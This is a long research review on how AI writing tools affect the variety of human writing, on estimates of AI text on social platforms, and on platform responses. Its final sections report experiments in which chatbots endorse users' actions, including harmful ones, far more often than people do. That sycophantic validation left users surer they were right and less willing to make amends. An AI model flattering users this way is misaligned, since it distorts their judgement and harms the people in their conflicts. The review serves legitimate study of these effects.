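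The researchers hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics, such as whether it is selfish to pursue risky sports. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 (a base model) and one with InstructGPT (a version that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback). When the writer pressed a key, the model offered five continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore.

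| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of main points in essays on the same topic (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct main points, as a share of all | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were about 8% more similar than essays written alone. The increase with GPT-3 was about a third as large and not statistically significant.

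The extra similarity among texts written with InstructGPT came from what the model wrote, not from heavier use of it. Writers accepted a suggestion about 70% of the times they asked for one, whichever model they had, and each model wrote about a third of the final text. But InstructGPT's five suggestions resembled one another almost twice as much as GPT-3's did, while the points that writers contributed themselves were equally varied with either model.

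This result is consistent with preference tuning making people's writing more uniform, but it can't establish that, because InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which open models usually lose most of their variety. The later experiments below provide even less evidence about preference tuning. They compare writing done with a tuned model to unaided writing, so they measure the effect of AI assistance as a whole.

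### Better stories that resemble one another

A model can make people's writing more alike even if it supplies only ideas. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning whether the writers had access to AI.

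Access to five AI ideas raised ratings of the stories' novelty by 8.1% and of their usefulness (roughly, how suitable and publishable they were) by 9.0%. Access to one idea raised them by 5.4% and 3.7%. The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 points with five. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equaled about 11% and 9% of that range.

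Doshi and Hauser compare writing stories with AI to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using AI, while readers as a group get a narrower range of stories.

Later research supports the direction of the effect, but its size is uncertain. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six results from studies with 1,017 participants. Ideas from people working with AI were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33).

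### How much of the draft people keep

In both of these experiments, people could use the model in only one way. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, instead let people chat with GPT-5 mini as they liked. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of the people in each trial had the chatbot. The researchers also promised half of the participants a bonus for originality and the other half one for technical quality.

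Most people who had the chatbot asked it for at least one complete draft, and many of the drafted stories began with phrases like "I woke up in…". On embedding-based measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the submitted texts. Editing therefore restored much of the variety, but the final texts were still significantly more alike than unaided writing in 19 of 28 tests.

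In the story trial, the difference in wording had almost disappeared by the time people submitted their work, but the embedding measures still showed a difference. Jo and Raghavan conclude that people changed the phrasing more than the underlying narrative and style.

The bonus for originality made AI-assisted pitches more varied on six of the seven embedding measures. For stories, most estimates also showed more variety but were not statistically significant. People working for the originality bonus still used the chatbot but kept less of its text. In the pitch trial, the median share of three-word sequences that came from the chatbot was 67% for them and 87% for people working for the quality bonus. Texts written for the originality bonus scored somewhat lower on technical quality.

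Competition may explain part of the difference, because only the most original quarter of participants could win the originality bonus, while everyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus. Neither bonus closely resembles the likes and comments that people seek on social media. Experience with AI didn't seem to help, since people who had used it more tended to keep more of its text.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) also found a large difference between light and heavy use. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. About half of the 55 used it lightly, for example to look something up, and their essays resembled the unaided ones. The heavy users' essays were very similar to one another and were 69% more likely than unaided essays to take no side. Heavy users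 also described their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone.

The researchers randomly decided who could use AI, but people chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more likely both to let the model write the essay and to end up neutral. The same problem affects Jo and Raghavan's finding that people who kept little AI text generally wrote as variedly as people without AI.

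### Asking a model only to edit

Asking a model to improve a finished draft can change what the draft says. Abdulhai and colleagues studied 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their essays after an expert commented on them, and the researchers gave the same essays and comments to three models. The students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and mostly in the same direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. For example, when one student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, changed the claim to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages.

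Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about meaning in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026). They had three models rewrite thousands of texts by people, and 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. The two results are compatible, because a rewrite that reverses the writer's conclusion can still get a high similarity score.

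Sourati and colleagues' main finding is that rewriting with a language model usually makes the complexity of writing style vary less from text to text. The statistically significant reductions in the variance of complexity scores ranged from 21% to 50%. One exception was a 23% increase when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of computer science abstracts.

They also looked for a similar change in about 780,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. The variance in complexity declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though in the abstracts it was already declining and then fell faster. The share of texts that an AI detector flagged in past months helped predict later variance for the Reddit stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles.

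This kind of prediction is weaker evidence than an experiment, because other changes over the same months could affect both AI use and writing style. For Reddit, the best-fitting model used data from the previous 20 months, which is a lot to estimate from only 83 months of data. The rewriting experiment shows more clearly that AI can cause this kind of uniformity, but it doesn't measure how much of the online decline AI caused.

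*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from the leading conference on human–computer interaction, published from 1982 to 2026, and found no lasting convergence in their writing. Vocabulary became more varied in recent years. Papers began to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, but by 2026 shared phrasing had returned to its historical level. The prose also became denser, and this change too began before authors could have used chatbots.

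These results don't directly contradict those of Sourati and colleagues, since texts can use a richer vocabulary while varying less in complexity. Researchers also have to present something new to get a paper accepted, and Jo and Raghavan's trials suggest that this kind of incentive preserves some variety. But the conference papers show that widespread use of AI doesn't make every kind of writing more uniform by every measure.

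### Whose style people move towards

If AI makes people write more alike, some may have to change their writing more than others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some received short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it.

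To see which group's style had shifted toward the other's, the researchers compared each group's AI-assisted writing with the other group's unaided writing. AI brought the Indians' texts closer to the Americans' unaided style by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' texts closer to the Indians' by 0.12.

Some of the change was in content. GPT-4o always suggested Christmas as the first festival and pizza or sushi as the first food. None of the Indians writing alone chose sushi, but it appeared in three essays that Indians wrote with AI. An unaided essay about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while an AI-assisted one focused on gifts, family gatherings and warmth. The emails changed too, although people had little reason to mention food or festivals in them. A classifier could tell Indian from American emails 83% of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60% of the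 time when they wrote with AI.

The direction of the shift is less certain than its reported significance suggests. Agarwal and colleagues treated every pair of texts as a separate observation, though thousands of pairs came from only 118 people. Jo and Raghavan point out that standard tests on such pairs understate the uncertainty, and they corrected for this in their own trials. The study by Agarwal and colleagues also can't show why GPT-4o favoured Western examples, which could be due to its pretraining text or its later training.

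### The Change.org natural experiment

Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, studied what happens when a whole platform adds an AI writing tool, which experiments with paid participants can't show. In 2023, Change.org, a site where people post petitions and collect signatures, added a tool that turns a short description of a cause into a draft petition. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access at the start of October, and Australian users got it in late December.

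Corpus and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 and focused on the eleven weeks when only some countries had the tool. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the countries with the tool to the change in Australia over the same period. If both would otherwise have followed the same trend, the gap between the two changes is the tool's effect.

Petitions in Australia and the other countries had followed similar trends before the tool arrived, which supports this assumption. A further analysis using New Zealand and India for comparison gave consistent results. The researchers could see who had access to the tool but not who used it. They used a classifier built to recognise the tool's writing to estimate that the tool had generated more than half of the petitions by users who had access.

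| Feature of the petitions | Before the tool | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words (49%) |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8 | +1.5 grades (19%) |
| Variety of vocabulary within a petition (0 to 1) | 0.80 | +0.05 (6%) |
| Mean similarity between petitions (−1 to 1) | 0.24 | +0.056 (23%) |

The average petition used a more varied vocabulary even as petitions became more alike. Short verbs such as "stop" and "let" had been the most common in titles, but "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent.

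Independent raters scored petitions written with access to the tool 0.96 standard deviations higher for writing quality and 0.86 higher for persuasiveness, both large differences. Yet the petitions didn't attract more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3). The true effect could be zero, but a large improvement is unlikely. The share with at least ten signatures did not improve either.

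Corpus and colleagues chose these low thresholds because a petition about a local street may need only a few dozen supporters. Even so, only 39% of petitions reached ten signatures and only 35% received a comment. Only signers can comment on a petition, so comments measure strong support and are weak evidence of whether the petition started a discussion.

The researchers also compared the first and second petitions of 4,611 people. The odds of receiving a comment fell by 25% from the first petition to the second among people who gained access to the tool in between, by about 18% among people who had access for neither, and by 34% among people who had it for both. The confidence intervals for the three groups overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that the tool reduced support, though Corpus and colleagues see the 25% drop as a sign that AI access goes with worse outcomes.

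### Why better-rated petitions won no more support

Corpus and colleagues offer three possible explanations but could not test any of them directly. The first is that the tool improved the prose but not the substance. A good petition often depends on local knowledge, and titles became less specific once people had the tool. The resident with the bus complaint might have titled her petition "Implement Reliable Public Transport for Our Community", though "Bring back the number 14 bus" would have told her neighbours more.

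Their second explanation is that readers suspected AI and trusted the petitions less. Change.org did not tell readers during those weeks that AI might have written a petition, so readers would have had to notice AI writing from its style. The third is that people felt less ownership of a petition they had barely written, and so promoted it less. This could matter a great deal, because petitions get most of their signatures through social networks, news coverage and direct appeals to friends.

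Another possibility, though only conjecture, is that good writing was never the main reason well-written petitions succeeded. Before the tool, committed people may have written more carefully and also campaigned harder. A tool that improves the writing without adding commitment would then leave support unchanged. This would also explain why writing quality stopped reliably predicting success after the tool arrived, and sometimes even predicted failure.

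It is also possible that people sign only a limited number of petitions, so improving most of them at once gives none an advantage. That seems less likely if most supporters arrive through a friend's link and never compare petitions.

Whatever the explanation, raters scored the new petitions higher, but the petitions won no more support from the public. This matters for preference tuning because a reward model trained on the raters' scores would have favoured the new petitions.

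### Do weaker and second-language writers gain?

AI could still improve public discussion by helping people who find writing difficult. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* cites earlier research in which lower-skilled workers gained the most from AI. Doshi and Hauser found the same pattern among story writers, whose creativity they had first measured with a word test. For the least creative writers, access to five AI-generated ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, and readers rated their stories as up to 26.6% better written. This brought them level with the most creative writers, who gained little from the ideas.

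No such benefit appeared on Change.org. Among 2,697 people whose first petition had received no comment within 30 days, those with access to the tool did no better with their second petition than those without it. The story raters judged the text itself, while a petition also needs people to act on it, so AI may help weaker writers more with improving their text than with getting people to act.

For people writing in a second language, the clearest measured benefit is speed. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the Indian participants, most of whom were not native English speakers, finished their tasks 35% faster with suggestions. The Americans finished 30% faster, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Indians accepted more suggestions but had to modify them more often, and they saved less time per suggestion. Their grammatical errors did not fall significantly. Readers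 did not rate the texts, so the study can't show whether AI made the writers easier to understand or more persuasive.

A generic petition may be much better than none for someone who would otherwise not write one, and its resemblance to other petitions matters little to that person. But the number of people writing petitions on Change.org did not rise noticeably after the tool arrived. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people who start petitions there already have a strong reason to write. If so, the difficulty of writing wasn't what had kept others away. They analysed only petitions in English and did not examine second-language writers separately, so they could have missed a benefit to that group.

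## Measurements of AI text on social platforms

Corpus and colleagues knew the date Change.org gave its users an AI writing tool. On most platforms, nobody outside the company knows which posts had AI help, so researchers use AI detectors to estimate it from the text. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text as AI, and where AI text is rare, the false flags can outnumber the real cases.

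### Correcting a detector's count

For their LinkedIn study, Wu and colleagues used EditLens, an open detector developed by the detection company Pangram and other researchers. It gives each text a probability for each of four classes, ranging from human-written to AI-generated. EditLens put 23.16% of the posts from June 2025 to February 2026 in the AI-generated class. It also put 6.56% of 109,355 posts from 2012 to March 2022 in that class, but those are almost certainly false positives because they predate ChatGPT.

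Let p be the true share of AI-generated posts, s the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of human posts that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged share = p · s + (1 − p) · f

and rearranging gives

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

If EditLens catches 90% of AI-generated posts, the corrected share for LinkedIn is (0.2316 − 0.0656) / (0.90 − 0.0656) ≈ 20%.

The 90% detection rate is an assumption. The corrected share would be 26% if the detection rate were 70%, and 18% if detection were perfect. The false-positive rate could also have changed, because the older posts came from a different data provider and people may have picked up phrasing from chatbots since then. If EditLens now flags 10% of human posts, the corrected share falls to 16%.

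The correction applies only to totals. In the 20% case, people wrote nearly a quarter of the flagged posts, and the formula can't identify which ones. A platform that demotes flagged posts would therefore demote some that people wrote, and researchers who use flagged posts as a sample of AI writing would include human writing in it.

Light editing is much harder to estimate. EditLens classed only 41.9% of the pre-ChatGPT posts as human-written and found signs of AI in the other 58%, compared with 85% of recent posts. The same formula gives a corrected share of 63% if the detector never misses an AI-assisted post, and 83% if it misses one in ten. The estimate is not very useful because such a small change in the assumptions moves it by 20 points.

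### Estimates for LinkedIn, Reddit and the web

Pangram has published figures on AI text for five platforms, and The Decoder reports them by post length. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined comments in 51 large Reddit communities. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of AI text on the whole public web from 5.1 million pages.

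| Texts | Dates | Detector | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn posts, 50 words or more | June 2025 – Feb 2026 | EditLens | 23% flagged, about 20% corrected |
| LinkedIn, 50–250 words / longer | Apr – June 2026 | Pangram 3 | 30% / 41% |
| Medium, 50–250 words / longer | Apr – June 2026 | Pangram 3 | 28% / 31% |
| X, 50–250 words / longer | Apr – June 2026 | Pangram 3 | 9% / 29% |
| Substack, 50–250 words / longer | Apr – June 2026 | Pangram 3 | 12% / 10% |
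| Reddit, 50–250 words / longer | Apr – June 2026 | Pangram 3 | 3% / 13% |
| Reddit comments, 250 tokens or more | 2022 – 2024 | Fast-DetectGPT | at most 8.5% in any community and month |
| Web pages, 500 characters or more | Aug 2026 | Two detectors, corrected | 24% |

Post length explains some of the spread. On four of the five platforms Pangram studied, longer posts were more likely to be AI-generated. *As social networks fill up with AI slop* quotes Pangram's report as finding that, across all five, 13.8% of all items and 25.7% of long ones were AI-generated. A single figure for "social media" therefore depends on the mix of platforms and post lengths.

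The samples also differ. Pangram's data come from a browser extension that checks posts as people scroll. PPC Land reports a total of 1,002,627 posts, all collected from users who had agreed to share their results. As 404 Media explains, this measures what people see rather than everything posted. Posts that a platform promotes are more likely to be included, and people who install an AI detector may follow unusual accounts. Wu and colleagues instead drew their posts from a commercial database of public LinkedIn activity.

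The estimates also depend on what each study counts as AI text. Pangram's figures cover posts that its detector classed as fully AI-generated, while Visokay and colleagues include pages that someone wrote and then revised with AI. La Cava and colleagues counted a comment only if the detector gave at least a 99% probability of AI authorship, and lowering this threshold to 95% doubled their estimate.

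The estimates in the table are less independent than they appear, because EditLens, Pangram 3 and one of the two detectors behind the web estimate all come from Pangram or its collaborators. If these detectors make the same errors, the LinkedIn and web figures could be wrong in the same direction.

Visokay and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to correct for detector errors. They used web pages from before 2022 to estimate false positives and texts of known origin to estimate misses, and they let the error rates vary with a page's language, length and type of site. One detector, Binoculars, caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English, so they used it only for English. After correction, AI text appeared on 33% of English-only pages and 17% of pages with no English, and on 29.5% of .com pages and 5.8% of .gov pages. The overall share had been rising by 8.1 percentage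 points a year since January 2025, so estimates made six months apart should differ by several points.

Pew Research Center has also estimated the share of web pages with AI text, but only for pages in English. Visokay and colleagues object that Pew reported the share flagged by one detector without correcting for the detector's errors, so any bias in the detector carries over into the estimate.

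On Reddit, La Cava and colleagues found the least AI text in communities devoted to discussion. In r/politics, it never exceeded 1.28% of long comments in a month, and about 2% of users posted all of it. The highest share, 8.5%, was in r/teenagers in February 2023, but the detector had flagged comments there before ChatGPT's release. Many of these early comments were repetitive and had no punctuation. La Cava and colleagues attribute them to cruder text generators, but they could also be false positives, since the detector flags text that is statistically typical according to a language model, and repetition is easy to predict. An earlier study by Sun and colleagues estimated that around 2.5% of Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 were AI text.

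### Do AI-assisted posts get more engagement?

Wu and colleagues mainly asked whether readers reward or punish AI-assisted posts. They scored 995,629 posts by 420,288 authors on a scale from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated). Authors with many followers might use more or less AI than others, so the main analysis compared each post with other posts by the same person. This comparison was possible for 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors.

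A 0.1 increase in a post's AI score was associated with 1.5% more engagement (reactions plus comments) and 1.9% more comments. For a post with the median 66 reactions and 5 comments, that is about one extra reaction per post and about one extra comment per ten posts.

The researchers then estimated how much of the association with engagement ran through particular features of the posts.

| Feature of posts with higher AI scores | Share of the association |
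|---|---|
| Greater length | 59.9% |
| Fewer links | 34.0% |
| Requests for engagement, including closing questions | 4.8% |
| Bullets, emoji and hashtags | −3.2% |
| Less positive tone | −3.1% |
| Unexplained | 7.6% |

Even the 4.8% overstates the role of engagement bait. Posts that ended with a question got slightly less engagement, and AI-assisted posts ended with one less often, which accounts for nearly half of the 4.8%. Explicit requests to comment, share or follow account for only about 2.5%.

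Posts that asked for a comment received about 60% more comments than the same author's other posts, which suggests that such requests draw responses. One example in the study is 'Comment "TRUST" and I'll send it to you', which can fill a comment section with repetitions of a single word. But only 3.1% of posts contained a request to comment, and a rise of 0.1 in the AI score increased that share to 3.2%.

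Two results don't fit the stereotype of AI writing. For the same rise in score, the share of posts that ended with a question fell from 9.7% to about 9.1%, and the tone became very slightly less positive. When different authors are compared, though, posts with higher AI scores ended with a question more often. People who use a lot of AI therefore seem to like closing questions, but their most AI-heavy posts have fewer of them. The fifth of authors with the highest scores also asked readers to share in 5.6% of their posts and to comment in 3.4%, compared with 2.2% and 1.0% for the fifth with the lowest scores. This difference may only reflect a stronger wish to reach more people.

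The study also provides a rare count of the stock construction "not just X, but Y" in public posts. The construction was more common in an author's higher-scoring posts, but this result is partly circular, since a detector trained on AI text may score a post higher for containing it.

A similar problem could affect the main result. If EditLens tends to give higher scores to longer posts, or treats links as a sign of human writing, the AI score could be associated with engagement through length and links even if AI had not affected either one. But if AI leads people to write longer posts, the extra length is part of its effect. With length, links, topic and several other features held constant, the association with engagement was close to zero, though a small association with comments remained. Readers apparently did not engage more or less with posts simply because they were written with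 AI.

Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors over time. Those whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 between the first and second half of their posting history gained 5.6% in engagement per post, while those whose score fell by at least 0.1 lost 6.4%. The first group did not ask for engagement more often than before, so such requests do not explain its gain. The two groups nearly swapped scores, with the first moving from 0.41 to 0.58 and the second from 0.58 to 0.41. Because the median author had only seven posts, some of these shifts could be ordinary variation between posts rather than people adopting or giving up AI.

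La Cava and colleagues found that Reddit users did not generally penalize AI comments either. They compared the votes on AI and human comments in 102 combinations of community and month. In 76 there was no consistent difference, and in 25 of the other 26 the AI comments scored higher. Ten of those were in a relationship advice forum. The comparison is weaker than the one for LinkedIn because it matches comments only by community and month, and the AI comments were considerably longer.

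### What models take to be engaging

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise what appeals to a crowd, as they should if preference tuning had taught them this. They used 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They ranked each answer by its votes relative to other answers to the same question, to control for differences in how many people saw each question. They then asked models from four families to write answers aimed at each of four levels of engagement.

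Another model scored these answers and a sample of 3,600 real ones for logic (explicit claims and support), affect (appeals to emotion and values) and expression (striking or memorable wording). The model-written answers aimed at higher engagement had more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Real answers with more votes tended to have more affect and expression, and slightly less explicit logic.

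Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple predictor on the AI answers' scores. It ranked other AI answers almost perfectly by their target level (correlation 0.95) but failed to rank real answers by votes (−0.07). Models asked to judge the real answers directly also did poorly, with correlations between their rankings and the votes ranging from −0.13 for ChatGPT to 0.18 for Claude.

People who saw the answers side by side reacted differently from voters on the platforms. One hundred annotators compared AI answers with matched real ones and chose which they would rather like or endorse. They preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of 134 comparisons (95% confidence interval 52% to 68%), even though they judged it less human in 93.3%. Raters in preference tuning make similar paired choices, so a model could learn to win such comparisons without learning what earns votes in public, and high approval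 from raters is a poor guide to how a post will do online.

The votes are an imperfect measure too, since they also depend on when an answer appeared and who wrote it. Still, the result agrees with the LinkedIn study in that AI text had a little less of the emotion that readers respond to. On LinkedIn, more positive posts got more engagement, and AI assistance made posts slightly less positive.

### Short replies and reply accounts

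The largest gap in this evidence is short text. Wu and colleagues and Pangram excluded anything under 50 words because such short texts give detectors too little to work with. The Reddit study required at least 250 tokens, or somewhat under 200 words, which excluded about three-quarters of the comments. The constructed reply to the bus complaint has 54 words and would barely qualify for the LinkedIn sample. Its first two sentences ("Thank you for raising this" and the praise that follows) would make a complete validating reply on their own, but that reply would have only 16 words, too few for any study in the table.

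Pangram analyzed Reddit replies separately and found that 98% were human-written. That suggests little AI text among the longer replies, but the remaining 2% is uncertain because a false-positive rate of 1% would account for about half of it.

La Cava and colleagues came closest to measuring validation in public replies, using classifiers to score comments for several social signals. In all five types of community, AI comments expressed "status", meaning admiration and appreciation, more strongly than human comments did. They also expressed more emotional support in three of the five. In discussion communities, they were less supportive than human comments but also less confrontational. These results are consistent with chatbots bringing some of their usual praise into public threads. However, the AI comments in the sample averaged over 300 words, so they were not typical of short "great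 point" replies.

No study appears to have followed accounts that mainly post AI replies or measured how many of a platform's comments they write. This makes the LinkedIn results harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues counted the comments on each post without examining who wrote them. Authors whose average AI score was 0.1 higher received about 13% more comments per post but about 4% fewer reactions, after adjusting for followers. More frequent requests for comments could explain part of that pattern. Automated comments, or groups of users who comment on one another's posts, could also explain some of it, but this is conjecture.

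### What LinkedIn and X did in 2026

In spring 2025, platforms' rules mostly addressed problems other than engagement bait. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected policy pages from 40 popular platforms and found that just over two-thirds explicitly described how they governed AI-generated content. Most of the platforms' measures applied existing rules on harmful content, which a bland, flattering comment doesn't violate, or dealt with disclosure.

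LinkedIn went further in 2026 by targeting low-value text. Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* reports that the company wanted to punish people for posting content without original insight or expertise, not for using AI tools. LinkedIn would usually leave such posts up but might stop them spreading beyond the author's immediate network. ChannelNews' *LinkedIn Moves To Reduce AI-Generated Spam Across User Feeds* lists formulaic writing, recycled motivational posts and obvious engagement bait among the targets.

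LinkedIn's description of unwanted comments resembles part of engagement-bait style. TechYes' *LinkedIn is cracking down on spammy AI-generated comments* quotes the company as including comments that "restate the original post without sharing anything new" and comments that automation tools post with little or no human involvement. The second sentence of the bus reply that begins "When a route disappears" would fit the first description, whoever wrote it.

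LinkedIn claimed 94% accuracy in early tests of its detection system but gave no data on false positives, as Creative Collaboration's *LinkedIn cracks down on AI slop with 94% detection accuracy* (2026) points out. Suppose the system correctly classifies 94% of generic posts and 94% of other posts. If one post in five is generic, about a fifth of the posts it demotes would not be generic. If one in fifty is generic, as might be the case for comments, that share would rise to about three-quarters.

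On 30 July, LinkedIn added a button that lets members report a post as "Seems like AI slop". SiliconANGLE's *LinkedIn cracks down on users posting 'AI slop' after previously encouraging it* (2026) reports that the company planned to extend the button to comments and use the reports to train its detection models. By late August, members had used the button more than a million times. Hari Srinivasan, LinkedIn's chief product officer, said that the reports and changes to the detection systems had cut views of content the company classifies as slop by 40%. TechSpot reports that LinkedIn has not said whether the total volume is falling.

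In November, LinkedIn began ranking suspected AI comments lower in the default "most relevant" order and notifying post authors only of comments that its system rates as high-quality. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments*, quotes Srinivasan as reporting "a >20% reduction in views of slop comments" in testing. The change to notifications may matter as much as the ranking, because someone who posts automated praise to get an author's attention gains little if the author never sees it.

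X concentrated on explicit requests for engagement. Hutchinson reports that accounts that repeatedly make them now face possible suspension as well as removal from the revenue-sharing programme. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that X's AI system, Grok, had become better at catching these accounts. The rule applies whether a person or a model wrote the request, and it removes a financial reason for making one.

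LinkedIn's percentages are hard to interpret because the company's own classifiers define what counts as slop. Views of flagged content would fall if people stopped posting it or if LinkedIn ranked it lower, but also if writers learned to avoid the phrases that trigger the classifier. Telling these causes apart would take an independent sample of posts and comments from before and after each change. Wu and colleagues' data end in February 2026, before any of these changes, so the small engagement advantage they found may no longer exist.

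## Experiments on people who receive validating replies

A chatbot can affect a public argument without writing any of it if people who consult it privately become more certain that they are right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models take the user's side and then tested how this affects the user.

### How often models endorse what people did

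The researchers gave 11 models the advice requests and Reddit posts used in *ELEPHANT*, along with 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They counted how often the replies explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

On the advice requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%. The models sided with the writer on 51% of the Reddit posts, although other users had judged all of those writers to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. Cheng and colleagues write that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This must mean percentage points, since a relative increase of 49% would raise 39% only to 58%.

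For the advice requests and harmful actions, these rates exclude replies that took no explicit position. The typical model took an explicit position on only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also reports endorsements as a share of all replies. By that measure, two of the models endorsed users' actions less often than people did on the advice requests, and the rest still endorsed them more often.

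### Three experiments on taking the user's side

In the first two experiments, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. Reddit users had judged each writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a reply that agreed with the Reddit verdict. The first experiment (804 people) also varied whether the reply sounded like a machine or a close friend. The second (801 people) varied whether the researchers said the reply came from a person or an AI.

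In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their past and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The conflict had to resemble one of four examples, such as going to an ex's art show without telling a partner. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The supportive version endorsed actions about as often as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did without such instructions.

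Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The repair score is the average of their ratings for three statements: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the supportive version. Participants rated trust from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

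| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

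All of these differences are statistically significant. The effects on judgement were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.81 to 1.26 for being in the right and −0.75 to −0.22 for willingness to repair. The published percentages imply that willingness to repair averaged about 4.9 after the disapproving chat and 4.4 after the supportive one, so even people the chatbot had supported leaned slightly towards making amends.

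Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person, which was the closest the study came to observing behaviour. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a supportive one.

Neither a friendly tone nor the supposed source of the reply had a significant effect on either judgement. Participants rated advice more highly when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced them no more than when they thought an AI had. The result on tone matters more for engagement-bait style, because a company could remove every warm phrase from its chatbot's replies and change little if the chatbot still told people they had done nothing wrong.

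The supportive model raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the disapproving model. This may partly explain the supportive model's effect.

### Support compared with disapproval

Every participant received either support or disapproval, so the experiments can't show how much support alone affected anyone. The one-point gap in the live chats may exist because support made people surer, because disapproval made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral condition because people often read "neutral" replies as support.

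The live chats also had no independent judge of who was at fault, and the researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous situations. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, and in those cases the supportive chatbot gave better advice than the disapproving one.

### Political topics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) included a neutral comparison in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated one group's views, questioned another's, and had no special instructions for a third, while a fourth group talked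 with it about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, switched to GPT-5 and to the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

Validating chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, and challenging ones had the opposite effect. Participants saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. After talking with a validating chatbot, they also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

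The third experiment (1,183 people) tested the effects of validation and facts separately. Some chatbots only affirmed or disputed the person's view, while others supplied facts for or against it. One-sided facts caused the change in extremity and certainty, while validation affected how much people enjoyed the chat. As in Cheng and colleagues' result on tone, the content of the reply changed people's judgement more than its warmth did.

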